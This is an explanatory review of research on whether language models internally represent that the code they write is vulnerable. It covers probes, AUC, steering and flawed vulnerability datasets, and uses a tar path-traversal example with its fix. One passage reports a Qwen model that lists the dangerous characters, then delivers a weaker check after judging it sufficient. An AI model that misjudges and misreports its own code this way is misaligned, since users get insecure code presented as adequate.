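# Do language models represent that the code they are writing is vulnerable, and how can this be tested on their own output?

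## Background: vulnerable code, model activations and what the question asks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often write programs that work but that an attacker can abuse. Some of these models can point out the flaw when asked to review the finished program. The question is whether the numbers a model computes while writing already distinguish an insecure program from a secure one, and whether that distinction affects the program it writes. Researchers can record these numbers for any open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, but it is less obvious what they would have to find in them to answer yes.

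### A flaw in a function that unpacks an archive

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. For example, a Python function might unpack a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others, into a folder the caller chooses. Whoever built the archive chose the names of the files inside it. Here are two versions of the function, with only the relevant lines.

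```python
# unchecked version
def unpack(archive, folder):
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        tar.extractall(folder)

# checked version
def unpack(archive, folder):
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for member in tar.getmembers():
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, member.name))
            if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
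                raise ValueError("file would land outside the folder")
        tar.extractall(root)
```

In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". An archive from a stranger may contain a file named `../../etc/passwd`, and on Python 3.13 or older the unchecked version writes that file outside the target folder, possibly over the system's list of users. The checked version first works out where each file would go and stops if any would land outside the target folder. Both versions behave the same with an ordinary archive, so a programmer who tests only whether the files are extracted will see no difference.

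Security specialists classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The tar flaw is an example of CWE-22, path traversal. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text from a user becomes part of a database command.

The task comes from CWEval, a benchmark that gives every coding task two tests, one for whether the program works and one for whether it withstands an attack. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) shows two answers from DeepSeek-Coder 33B, one with a check and one without, to prompts that differ by one character.

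"Secure" here means secure against a particular attack on a particular version of Python. According to the Python documentation's *tarfile* page, `extractall` has refused to write outside the target folder by default only since Python 3.14; on older versions the caller has to request this with `filter="data"`. OSV's security advisory *PSF-2025-9* (2025) describes a bug that allowed writes outside the folder even with the filter on. The hand-written check above examines only names, so it can miss links in the archive that redirect a harmless-looking name to another place. DeepSeek-Coder's check is weaker still because it compares paths character by character, so a folder called `/srv/out-old` passes as part of `/srv/out`.

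### How often current models write vulnerable code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent count, covering seven model families over three successive releases. The 32 models each wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, 380,800 in total, from prompts that described the job without mentioning security. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

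The trend is downward but uneven. OpenAI's figure was 30% with GPT-4o in 2024 and had improved by GPT-5 in 2025, but it did not improve further with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's flagship became much more capable and also more secure, but by similar amounts, so the gap between working code and safe code barely changed.

On path traversal, at least half of the working programs from each of the newest models were insecure, except those from GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reading answers to the archive task, Santos de Moura and colleagues found Python programs that call `extractall` without a filter, and Go programs that mostly contain a check the model wrote unprompted. The benchmark has only one or two tasks for several CWEs, so these findings are more about the tasks than about the weakness in general. But a similar difference between languages appeared with YAML, a common format for settings files.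 Where the prompt imported an unsafe YAML loader, Python programs mostly used it, and 80% of the working ones were insecure. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure. A good deal of insecure output may therefore come from habit, with the model writing the line that most often follows, which wouldn't require it to represent the code as vulnerable.

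The rate of vulnerable code depends heavily on the test set. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that reason at length before they answer, and counted only programs that worked. Depending on the model, 13.2% to 35.6% of these programs failed the security tests on CWEval tasks, and 42.6% to 61.3% failed on the SecCodeBench benchmark. In a 2021 study, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs were vulnerable in scenarios they had picked for their risk. That figure is still cited, but it is weak evidence about models of 2026.

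The evidence is mixed on how well models spot these flaws when asked. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, took 89 programs whose flaws an automated solver had proven and gave each back to the model that had written it. The models flagged 70 of them (78.7%). These models were of the GPT-4o generation, and the solver ran in an analysis tool owned by the company Blain and Noiseux founded. The set also contained no secure programs, so the result doesn't show whether the models can tell vulnerable code from secure code. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own programs, but so would a model that calls everything vulnerable. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, showed five open-weight models both a vulnerable function and its repaired version. In 72–97% of cases, the model wrote the same verdict for both. These models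 were fairly small, and stronger ones do better. Melo, Catarino and colleagues note in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) that language models have now found previously unknown flaws in real systems. Some models can therefore recognise some of the flaws they fail to avoid, but anyone who relies on this should check it for the model they are using.

### What a model computes while it writes

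A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. In the notation that Yan and Yao (2026) use in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, the model receives a prompt $p$ and produces a response $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_T)$. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

$$P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}),$$

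the software draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the model runs again on the text that is now one token longer. Because of the draw, the same prompt can yield the checked tar function on one run and the unchecked one on the next.

Between text and probabilities lies a stack of layers. At every token and every layer the model computes vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and these are its activations. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

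$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{output of layer } \ell \text{ at token } t.$$

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Yan and Yao's experiments, has 32 layers, and its residual stream at each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer includes an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

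The vector at a given token thus depends only on the text up to that token. Feeding the model a prompt and a partial program it wrote earlier, a procedure known as teacher forcing, reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding differences. The model has no separate record of who wrote a line and can only infer this from the text, for instance from the markup that opens its turn in a chat. The random draw of the next token happens after the vectors are computed, so two runs from the same prompt have identical activations until their first differing token. Before that point, no analysis of the activations can tell whether the checked or the unchecked program will follow.

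### How to fit a probe and read its AUC

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. The usual choice is a linear one. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, and a logistic function then turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

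A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. To fit the probe, the researcher collects programs with a label, $y = 1$ for vulnerable and $y = 0$ for secure, runs the language model over each, and stores the vector from one layer, either at one chosen token or averaged over all of them. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity small, which penalises confident mistakes most:

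$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\Big].$$

Training the probe does not change the language model. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred programs, even a random one, so only its performance on programs outside the training set is informative.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUC (area under the curve, called AUROC in some papers), which is the chance that the probe gives a random vulnerable program a higher score than a random secure one. Suppose two vulnerable programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The vulnerable program scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

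The AUC misleads people in two ways. First, it doesn't account for how rare vulnerable programs are. A probe with an AUC somewhat above 0.8 might flag 70% of vulnerable programs and 20% of secure ones. If 13% of all programs are vulnerable, only about a third of the programs it flags are actually vulnerable. Second, the AUC can differ widely from the share of matched pairs that a probe ranks correctly. Melo and colleagues had eight code models read C functions before and after a security fix. In 87–88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along one fixed direction in activation space than the repaired version, yet the highest AUC on single programs was 0.648. Programs differ from one another far more than they differ from their own repaired versions, so it is hard to tell whether a program is vulnerable without its repaired version for comparison.

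### Four things the question can mean

The claim that a model represents that it is writing vulnerable code can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The *recognition claim*, the most modest, is that the model's activations separate vulnerable from secure code that the model reads. To test it, a researcher feeds the model both versions of the tar function and many other such pairs, then fits a probe to the activations. The claim gains support if the probe succeeds on projects and types of flaw that were absent from its training data. Wiryadi trained probes on four CWEs and tested them on 147 disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. Depending on the model, the probe scored the vulnerable function above its repair in 61–67% of cases, which is weak support, since guessing gives 50%. Scores that drop to chance on new types of flaw would count against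 the claim, as would a classifier that does just as well by counting words in the source text.

According to the *forecast claim*, activations from before the flaw appears predict that it will appear. For the tar task, the researcher would take the vector at the end of the prompt, as Sternfeld and colleagues do in their study of mutated prompts, or at some later token before the call to `extractall`. The forecast has to be more accurate than one based only on the known rate of flaws for each task, and if it isn't, that would count against the claim. Beating chance isn't enough, because if a model omits the check in nine of ten tar functions and almost never makes a mistake when it sorts a list, a probe that detects only the topic of the prompt will still predict flaws well. Even a forecast that passes this test may rest on something other than security, such as an early sign that the answer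 will be short. Since repeated runs of one prompt start from the same vectors, a reading at the end of the prompt can at best give the odds of a flaw for that prompt and can't tell apart the runs that turn out flawed from those that don't.

The headline question seems to be about the *own-output claim*, which holds that a model's activations mark its own code as insecure during ordinary writing, even when nobody asks about security. Evidence for it has to come from programs the model wrote under prompts that do not mention security. The most informative comparison is a within-prompt pair, one secure and one vulnerable program that the same model wrote from the same prompt. The claim gains support if the probe's score rises after the unchecked call to `extractall` and stays low in the checked program, and if the same probe shows this pattern for unrelated flaws. A signal that appears only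 when the prompt requests a review would count against the claim. So would a signal that stays just as high when the program unpacks an archive it built two lines earlier, because the missing check is harmless there and the probe must be responding to the wording of the code. "Own" here means that the prompts and programs come from the model's normal use. The claim does not require the model to have a sense of having written the code, which the activations could contain only as far as the text reveals it.

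The *influence claim* is the further claim that the internal signal of insecurity affects which code the model writes. Observing the signal cannot establish this, so the researcher has to remove or strengthen it during generation (steering is one way) and count how many vulnerable programs result. The claim gains support if the count changes and the programs still work, while equally large changes in random directions do not change the count. If the signal is fully removed and the model still writes the same share of unchecked tar functions, that is evidence against the claim. The signal might lead the model to add the check, or it might be part of what leads the model to omit it.

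Yan and Yao give some reason to treat the own-output and influence claims separately. They sampled safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and studied its attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they measured how well a probe could separate the two kinds of program, and how much the model's preference for the safe program shifted when they switched the head off. Across five CWEs, the two measures were practically unrelated, with rank correlations no larger than 0.072 in size, so the heads with the best probes were not the ones that most affected the model's preference. However, they ran the second measurement only on the 256 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

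### Why a decodable signal is not yet knowledge

A linear probe with a high AUC shows that the model has arranged information about vulnerability so that a weighted sum of its activations can recover it. This is not enough to show that the model knows its code is insecure. The model computes its activations from the tokens, which, together with facts such as the Python version, determine whether the program is vulnerable. *Conditional probing* (2021) appeals to a basic result of information theory, that a transformation giving every input a distinct output preserves all the information the input carries about any property. So if the activations preserve the text, they contain information about its vulnerability, just as a printout of the program would, or a list that assigned each program a unique serial number.

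The weighted sum may also be detecting something other than vulnerability. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies on which word is present, since particular words tend to belong to particular categories. The same could happen with the tar functions. The checked version is longer, contains a loop and calls `commonpath`, and a probe could use any one of these differences to label both versions correctly, even if the activations contained no information about attackers.

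Even if the probe detects insecurity itself, the model may not use that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Probes test the first condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In a synthetic experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a model encoded a property that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise and that was irrelevant to the model's task, and a probe recovered it well above chance.

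A probe's failure is also limited evidence. A model cannot use a property that no method could extract from its activations, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability necessary, but not sufficient, for use. But a linear probe is only one method of extraction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work on syntax in which nonlinear probes recovered structure more accurately than linear ones, and Melo and colleagues would have missed the 87–88% they found in pairs if they had looked only at single programs. A poor AUC may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form the probe cannot detect.

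A fact can be readable from a model without the model applying it to its own work. This is easiest to see when no probe is needed, as in a run that Han and colleagues describe. An open-weight Qwen model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its written reasoning, the model correctly listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, since either lets an attacker redirect the request to another site. It then drafted a check that tests only for slashes and empty strings, reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged, even though any later step could have used the earlier list.

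## What probes find on fixed collections of labelled code

When a developer fixes a security flaw, the project's history keeps the function from before and after the fix, so a dataset can label the earlier version vulnerable and the later one secure. Any mistakes in the history carry over into the labels. SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, contains such pairs for nine CWEs. Four of them (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection) come mostly from Python code. The other five are mostly memory errors in C, such as reading past the end of a buffer. PatchEval, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, collects publicly disclosed vulnerabilities together with their patches. It is meant to test whether models can write the patch, but the versions before and after can also be used for probing.

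A model that processes these pairs reads finished functions and writes nothing, so probes on SVEN and PatchEval can test only the recognition claim.

### Types of flaw that were in the training data

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate linear probe for each of SVEN's nine CWEs, using about 50 to 150 functions per probe. Each probe received the vector at the last token of the input from one of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight family of programming models. The probes correctly classified an average of 69% of held-out functions across the nine CWEs on the 3B model, 79% on the 7B model and 82% on the 14B model. Guessing would give 50%. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes (72%, 77% and 80%).

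In these runs, the input also included a few example functions, each labelled as vulnerable or not. Without the examples, accuracy fell to 66%, 68% and 75%, so part of the signal depends on earlier text about vulnerabilities. A model writing code for someone who never mentions security gets no such cue, so the lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

The test sets were small. Accuracies for single CWEs come only in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests about ten test functions per type and 90 in all. If so, the 95% interval around the 82% runs from roughly 73% to 89%, and results for single types mean little. The probe on the 14B model got every SQL injection function right and 60% of the out-of-bounds reads, a gap of about four functions. Pooled results are somewhat more reliable. On the 14B model, the probes were right about nine times in ten on the mostly Python types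 and seven in ten on the mostly C types. This may be because a Python injection flaw often shows on a single line, where the program pastes a user's text into a command, while whether a C function reads past its buffer depends on sizes and index values that may be set outside the function.

Wiryadi trained one probe for each of five models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on all four types of Python vulnerability together. The probe could use any layer, and it could take the average of the activations over all tokens, the activations at the last token, or the maximum of each activation across the function. The maximum usually did best in cross-validation, which would suit a flaw that sits in one place. Wiryadi put all functions from a project in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen other code from the same project. Yu and colleagues sampled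 at random within each type and describe no such separation. On 152 held-out SVEN samples, Wiryadi's probes reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 and classified 72–77% correctly.

The two studies roughly agree on familiar types of Python flaw but differ on C. In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, probes scored at chance on the types that occur mainly in C and C++. The cause could be the language, the type of flaw or the number of samples, and Wiryadi does not settle which.

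*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict how complex a function is, for instance how many independent paths run through it. It used the results to decide how many layers could be removed from a model before training it further. The 86.9% accuracy it reports comes from models after that further training, which used labelled vulnerable code, so it is not evidence about what the original activations contained. The study tests none of the four claims, although Wiryadi cites it as earlier work on probing for vulnerabilities.

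### Types of flaw that were absent from the training data

A probe trained on SQL injection can recognise more SQL injection just by detecting strings being joined near a database query. Wiryadi therefore applied the SVEN probes, without retraining, to 234 Python vulnerabilities from PatchEval whose CWE labels include none of the four training types. The patch changed a single function in 147 of them, and these give the cleanest comparison.

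The measure is the paired win-rate. The probe scores the vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and a pair counts as a win if the vulnerable one scores higher:

$$\text{win-rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with } \hat{p}_{\text{vul}} > \hat{p}_{\text{fix}}}{\text{pairs with } \hat{p}_{\text{vul}} \neq \hat{p}_{\text{fix}}}.$$

A win can be by any margin, so scores of 0.91 and 0.90 count as one, even though a threshold of 0.5 would flag both functions. The table gives the win-rates in percent, next to the AUC on SVEN. The last column gives the best win-rate Wiryadi got by prompting the same model.

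| Model | AUC, held-out SVEN | Known types (169 flaws) | New types (all 234) | New types, single function (147) | Best prompting (same 147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 64.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 56.2 |

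On the 147 single-function pairs, the probes for all five models do modestly better than guessing, but with so few pairs each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because all five probes were trained on the same functions and tested on the same pairs. If those pairs share a superficial feature with SVEN, it could raise all five scores.

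Probes on the two Qwen models score about ten points lower on new vulnerability types than on known ones, so part of what they learned was specific to the flaws in their training data. Probes on the other three models drop by three points or less, though their scores started lower. A good score on SVEN also didn't predict a good score elsewhere. DeepSeek-Coder has nearly the highest AUC on SVEN but the lowest win-rate on new types, while Devstral-Small has the lowest AUC but the highest win-rate on the single-function pairs.

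A win-rate also overstates how well a probe can judge a function alone, because ranking two versions of one function is easier, as it was with the C functions that Melo, Catarino and colleagues studied. Wiryadi's probes are therefore likely to perform less well than 61–67% might suggest when they have to judge a function without its repaired version. Wiryadi names a calibrated threshold for single functions as the main step still missing before deployment.

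### What the same models answer when asked

Both studies argue that a model's activations contain more information about vulnerabilities than the model reports when asked. Yu and colleagues gave each model a description of the CWE, two vulnerable examples and two secure ones, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a function was vulnerable. The three Qwen models whose probes reached 69–82% answered correctly in 51%, 49% and 40% of cases. The 14B model scored only 40% because 27% of its replies contained no usable answer. About 55% of its usable answers were correct.

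These averages combine very different results. In tests for C-type flaws, the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder called nearly every function secure, whether or not it was vulnerable. On SQL injection, the same model correctly identified 99% of vulnerable functions and 68% of secure ones. For some flaws, then, the model's written answers reflect some of the knowledge. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't assume that current flagship models would score as low.

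Wiryadi distinguished the verdict a model writes from the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model gives "YES, vulnerable" a probability of 0.31 for the flawed function and 0.27 for the repaired one. It will most likely write NO for both, but a researcher can still rank the pair correctly by comparing the probabilities. Wiryadi's models produced such ties, writing the same verdict for both versions, on 72–97% of pairs. They gave the fully correct answer, YES for the vulnerable version and NO for the repair, on only 1–13%.

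Much of the gap between activations and answers therefore comes from reducing a graded score to a single word. The probe has a smaller advantage over the probabilities. It had the higher win-rate for all five models under all three prompts, but the difference was statistically significant for three models when the prompt contained no examples and for four when it contained a few. When the model first reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought), prompting reached 45–58% and the probe's lead was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

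DeepSeek-Coder's results also show that comparing the probe with a plain prompt isn't quite fair. Prompted without examples, the model ranked only 33.6% of pairs correctly, far below chance. In about two thirds of the pairs, it gave the repaired function the higher probability of being vulnerable. Reversing its answers would have been correct about 66% of the time on the functions for which it gave an answer, better than the probe's 60.8%. The model's output therefore did distinguish the two versions, but with the wrong sign. It may have rated the repaired functions as more likely to be vulnerable because they contain more validation code, though Wiryadi did not test this. The probe could learn the sign from labelled training data, which the plain prompt lacked. A fairer test would also fit a small classifier to the model's yes/no probabilities.

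### A direction for security, and how single tokens align with it

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) report that models are often aware of vulnerabilities while generating insecure code. This comes closer to the claim that models represent vulnerabilities in their own output. The evidence is based on a single direction in activation space, which they call the security concept vector.

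To build it, they took pairs of snippets, one vulnerable and one corrected, from a synthetic dataset. The prompt shows both snippets, marked (A) and (B), and asks the model to choose one, without mentioning security. Wendlinger and colleagues then append each answer in turn and record the residual stream at the answer. With $h_i^{+}$ for the vector when the answer names the secure snippet of pair $i$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the vector when it names the insecure one, the concept vector is the average difference:

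$$v_{\text{sec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

The text before the answer is identical in both cases. The secure snippet is (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter averages out. About 50 pairs were enough for the vector to stabilize. In Llama-3.1-8B, secure and insecure answers formed clearly separate groups at layer 15 of 32. This is some support for the recognition claim, but only for a model that is shown both versions.

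It is less clear that the vector stands for security in particular. In the example prompt that Wendlinger and colleagues print, the two snippets also call different libraries, so the vector might represent "the better snippet" in some broader sense. They checked this with a second vector, built in the same way from correct programs and copies with bugs added by hand. The comparison uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

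$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The similarity between the security and correctness vectors was 0.02 in Llama-3.1 and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, so the two clearly overlap in DeepSeek. The value near zero in Llama could mean that the model has a separate security direction, or that it did not represent the subtle bugs, which would make the correctness vector mostly noise. Security vectors from Python, C++ and Java were much more similar to each other, at 0.58 to 0.95 depending on the model and the languages, so the security direction is at least not tied to one language's syntax.

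For the claim about awareness, Wendlinger and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the security vector and the activations at each token of a program. Their plot shows two password-hashing functions, one secure and one that uses MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can crack quickly. The three tokens with the highest similarity are all in the secure function, and the three with the most negative similarity are in the MD5 version.

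The own-output claim predicts this kind of pattern, but two functions can't show that it occurs often. That would require counting how often it occurs across many programs, with vulnerable and secure ones sampled from the same prompt. The example also has a simpler explanation. Security texts routinely warn against MD5, so its name alone may push the activations away from the secure direction, even in a program that uses MD5 harmlessly, such as to detect duplicate files.

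The same caution applies to probes for types of flaw. Wendlinger and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B only insecure snippets, from four groups such as unsafe use of `eval` and poor memory handling. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.41 at the first layer to 0.72 at layer 14. The activations clearly differ between groups, but a snippet that calls `eval` also uses different vocabulary from one that allocates memory in C. None of the snippets was secure, so the result concerns the kind of code more than its safety.

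### Which version a model considers more likely

Without a probe, researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to code from before and after a security fix. Melo, Reis and colleagues did this for 2,516 pairs in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*. They tested six models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and report a bias toward insecure code in about 92% of cases.

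A pair counts toward the 92% if at least one of three measures favours the vulnerable version: the summed log-probability of its tokens, its perplexity (a per-token measure of how surprising the text is) or the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Three independent coin tosses would produce at least one head 87.5% of the time. The measures are not independent, but the comparison shows that a pair can easily meet this criterion by chance, so the 92% is weaker evidence than it seems.

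On the summed log-probability alone, the vulnerable version wins in 84–85% of pairs. Here length becomes a problem. Every additional token lowers the sum, and the repaired versions are on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose a vulnerable snippet has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and its repair has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each:

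$$10 \ln 0.5 \approx -6.9, \qquad 15 \ln 0.6 \approx -7.7.$$

The repaired version has a lower total probability because it is longer, although its tokens are more predictable on average. Perplexity, which corrects for length, is lower for the secure version in 73–76% of the real pairs. But perplexity is also biased, because long and repetitive code is easy to predict.

Melo and colleagues reply that length doesn't explain the effect, because the difference in length barely correlates with which version wins. This isn't fully convincing, because if a slightly longer repair already loses most of the time, a much longer one can't lose much more often, and the correlation will be weak even if length is responsible. In about 60% of pairs, both per-token measures favour the secure version and only the sum favours the vulnerable one, as we would expect if length were responsible.

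The objection doesn't apply to some cases. One fix in the numerical library NumPy only moved a size check ahead of the code it was supposed to protect, so both versions have the same length. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gave the vulnerable order a log-probability of −300.2 and the repaired order −305.1, which makes the vulnerable one more than 100 times as likely. This still doesn't show that the model would write the vulnerable version. Picking the most likely token at each step can produce a text with a lower total log-probability than the alternative, although Melo and colleagues argue that it produces the version with the higher total. The study measures output probabilities, not activations, so it is relevant to how models come to write flaws but doesn't test any of the four claims.

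### How much support this gives the recognition claim

The best evidence for the recognition claim is Wiryadi's test on new types of flaw, which rules out that the probes merely memorised what four kinds of Python bug look like. This evidence is still weak, and it covers only Python and models of moderate size. Yu and colleagues report higher accuracies, but they tested each probe only on the type of flaw it was trained on. Neither study shows how well a classifier that only counts words would do on the same functions. The probes may therefore rely on signs of repair, such as an extra check or a call to an escaping function, which such a classifier could detect just as well without a language model.

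Wiryadi suggests code written by AI agents as the natural next test. An open-weight model would review the agent's code, because the most widely used agents are closed and their activations can't be accessed. A good result would extend the claim that models recognise vulnerable code from human-written to machine-written code, but the model would still be reading someone else's program. The result would bear on whether models recognise vulnerabilities in their own output only if the reviewer and the agent were the same model and the activations came from the original coding prompt, with no request for a review.

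## Why fixed collections cannot settle the question

Wiryadi's results and those of Yu and colleagues come from small test sets. The experiments could be repeated on several larger collections, each with thousands of vulnerable functions, but these have problems of their own. Many of their labels are wrong, the same code often appears in both the training and the test data, and vulnerable functions differ from repaired ones in ways that have little to do with security. Careful curation can remove much of this, but it can't change the fact that someone other than the model wrote the code, which is a more serious obstacle to claims about the model's own output.

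### Labels taken from security fixes

When a commit (a saved set of code changes) fixes a disclosed vulnerability, large collections usually label every function it changed as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that such a commit often changes other things too, such as the spacing of nearby code or the way other functions call the repaired one. Functions with only these side changes get the same labels.

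*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces one such case in zstd, a data compression library. The fix for a 2019 vulnerability added a missing check on the size of the output buffer to one function and only debugging messages to three others. BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, labels all four as vulnerable. When Zhang and Chen ran the old code on a crafted input, the function missing the check wrote a byte past the end of the buffer. The changed lines in the other three ran without a fault.

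The table shows the percentage of such labels that proved correct when checked. Ding and colleagues' figures come from hand-checked samples of about 50 functions, some of them from earlier work. Risse and colleagues, whose audit Zhang and Chen summarise, checked 100 functions per collection by hand. Zhang and Chen themselves tested all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three collections. They used an AI agent to rebuild each old program, write inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and run the versions from before and after the fix.

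| Collection | Correct (Ding and colleagues) | Correct (Risse and colleagues) | Confirmed by running (Zhang and Chen) | Rejected (Zhang and Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 94 | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | 86–92 | – | 92 | 1 |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 65 | 56 | 11 |
| BigVul | 25 | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Devign | 24 | 47 | – | – |

The remaining functions in the last two columns are undecided. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid this problem. They labeled a function vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to that function.

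These audits are not definitive either. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of the 92 BigVul functions for which both reached a verdict, about as often as two teams of human auditors agreed with each other. A "confirmed" function has some real defect, but not necessarily the disclosed one or one that an attacker can reach.

Risse and colleagues also found that none of the 104 BigVul and DiverseVul functions they accepted as vulnerable could be judged from the function alone. The flaw may depend on what the caller passes in, for instance. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) describes another case, in which the fix adds a check in one function to protect a dangerous operation in another. The function labelled vulnerable then doesn't contain the dangerous operation. A probe that reads isolated functions and still scores very well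 on such a collection is probably picking up something besides the flaw.

Ding and colleagues show that a good score can be misleading. They trained StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, to detect vulnerabilities in BigVul, where it reached an F1 of 0.68. On PrimeVul its F1 was 0.03. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96% to 97%, because nearly all functions in PrimeVul are safe and the model labelled nearly all of them safe. Training on PrimeVul raised the F1 only to 0.18. In matched pairs, the retrained model labelled both versions correctly 2.3% of the time and labelled both safe 88.3% of the time.

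We can't attribute the whole drop to labels, since PrimeVul also removes duplicates, uses later code for testing than for training and contains a smaller share of vulnerable functions. Zhang and Chen come closer to isolating the effect of labels. They took detectors trained on BigVul's original labels and scored the same predictions against the corrected ones. For LineVul, a detector built on an older code model, precision (the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable) fell from 0.91 to 0.47. From the precision with and without the relabelled functions, we can calculate that the audit had reversed the labels of about 38% of the functions LineVul flagged. LineVul had apparently learned to recognise code changed by a security fix, whether or not it contained a flaw. Its AUC barely changed, so a researcher who reported only the AUC would have missed this.

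Wrong labels are a smaller worry for the probes trained on SVEN. Ding and colleagues found 47 of 50 sampled functions correctly labelled, though with so small a sample the true share could be as low as 84%. The accuracy of the CWE tags also matters, because Wiryadi used them to decide which flaws were new to the probe. *R+R* (2025), an audit of data for automatic program repair, found many samples with the wrong tag. The zstd flaw is officially classified as a race condition, an error of timing between parallel tasks, but the defect Zhang and Chen triggered was a missing size check. If a test set contains many such mistakes, some of the flaws counted as new will be of types the probe has already seen.

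### Copies, shared projects and remembered advisories

Programmers copy code, so a random split can place nearly the same function in both the training set and the test set. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in the BigVul collection, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, had an exact copy in the training data. Near-copies are much more common. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) counts two functions as near-copies if they share at least 80% of their five-token sequences. In VulSpot, a new collection of half a million functions, a random split of the C and C++ functions left 57% of the vulnerable test functions with a near-copy in the training data. Keeping functions from the same commit on the same side of the split still left 16% with one.

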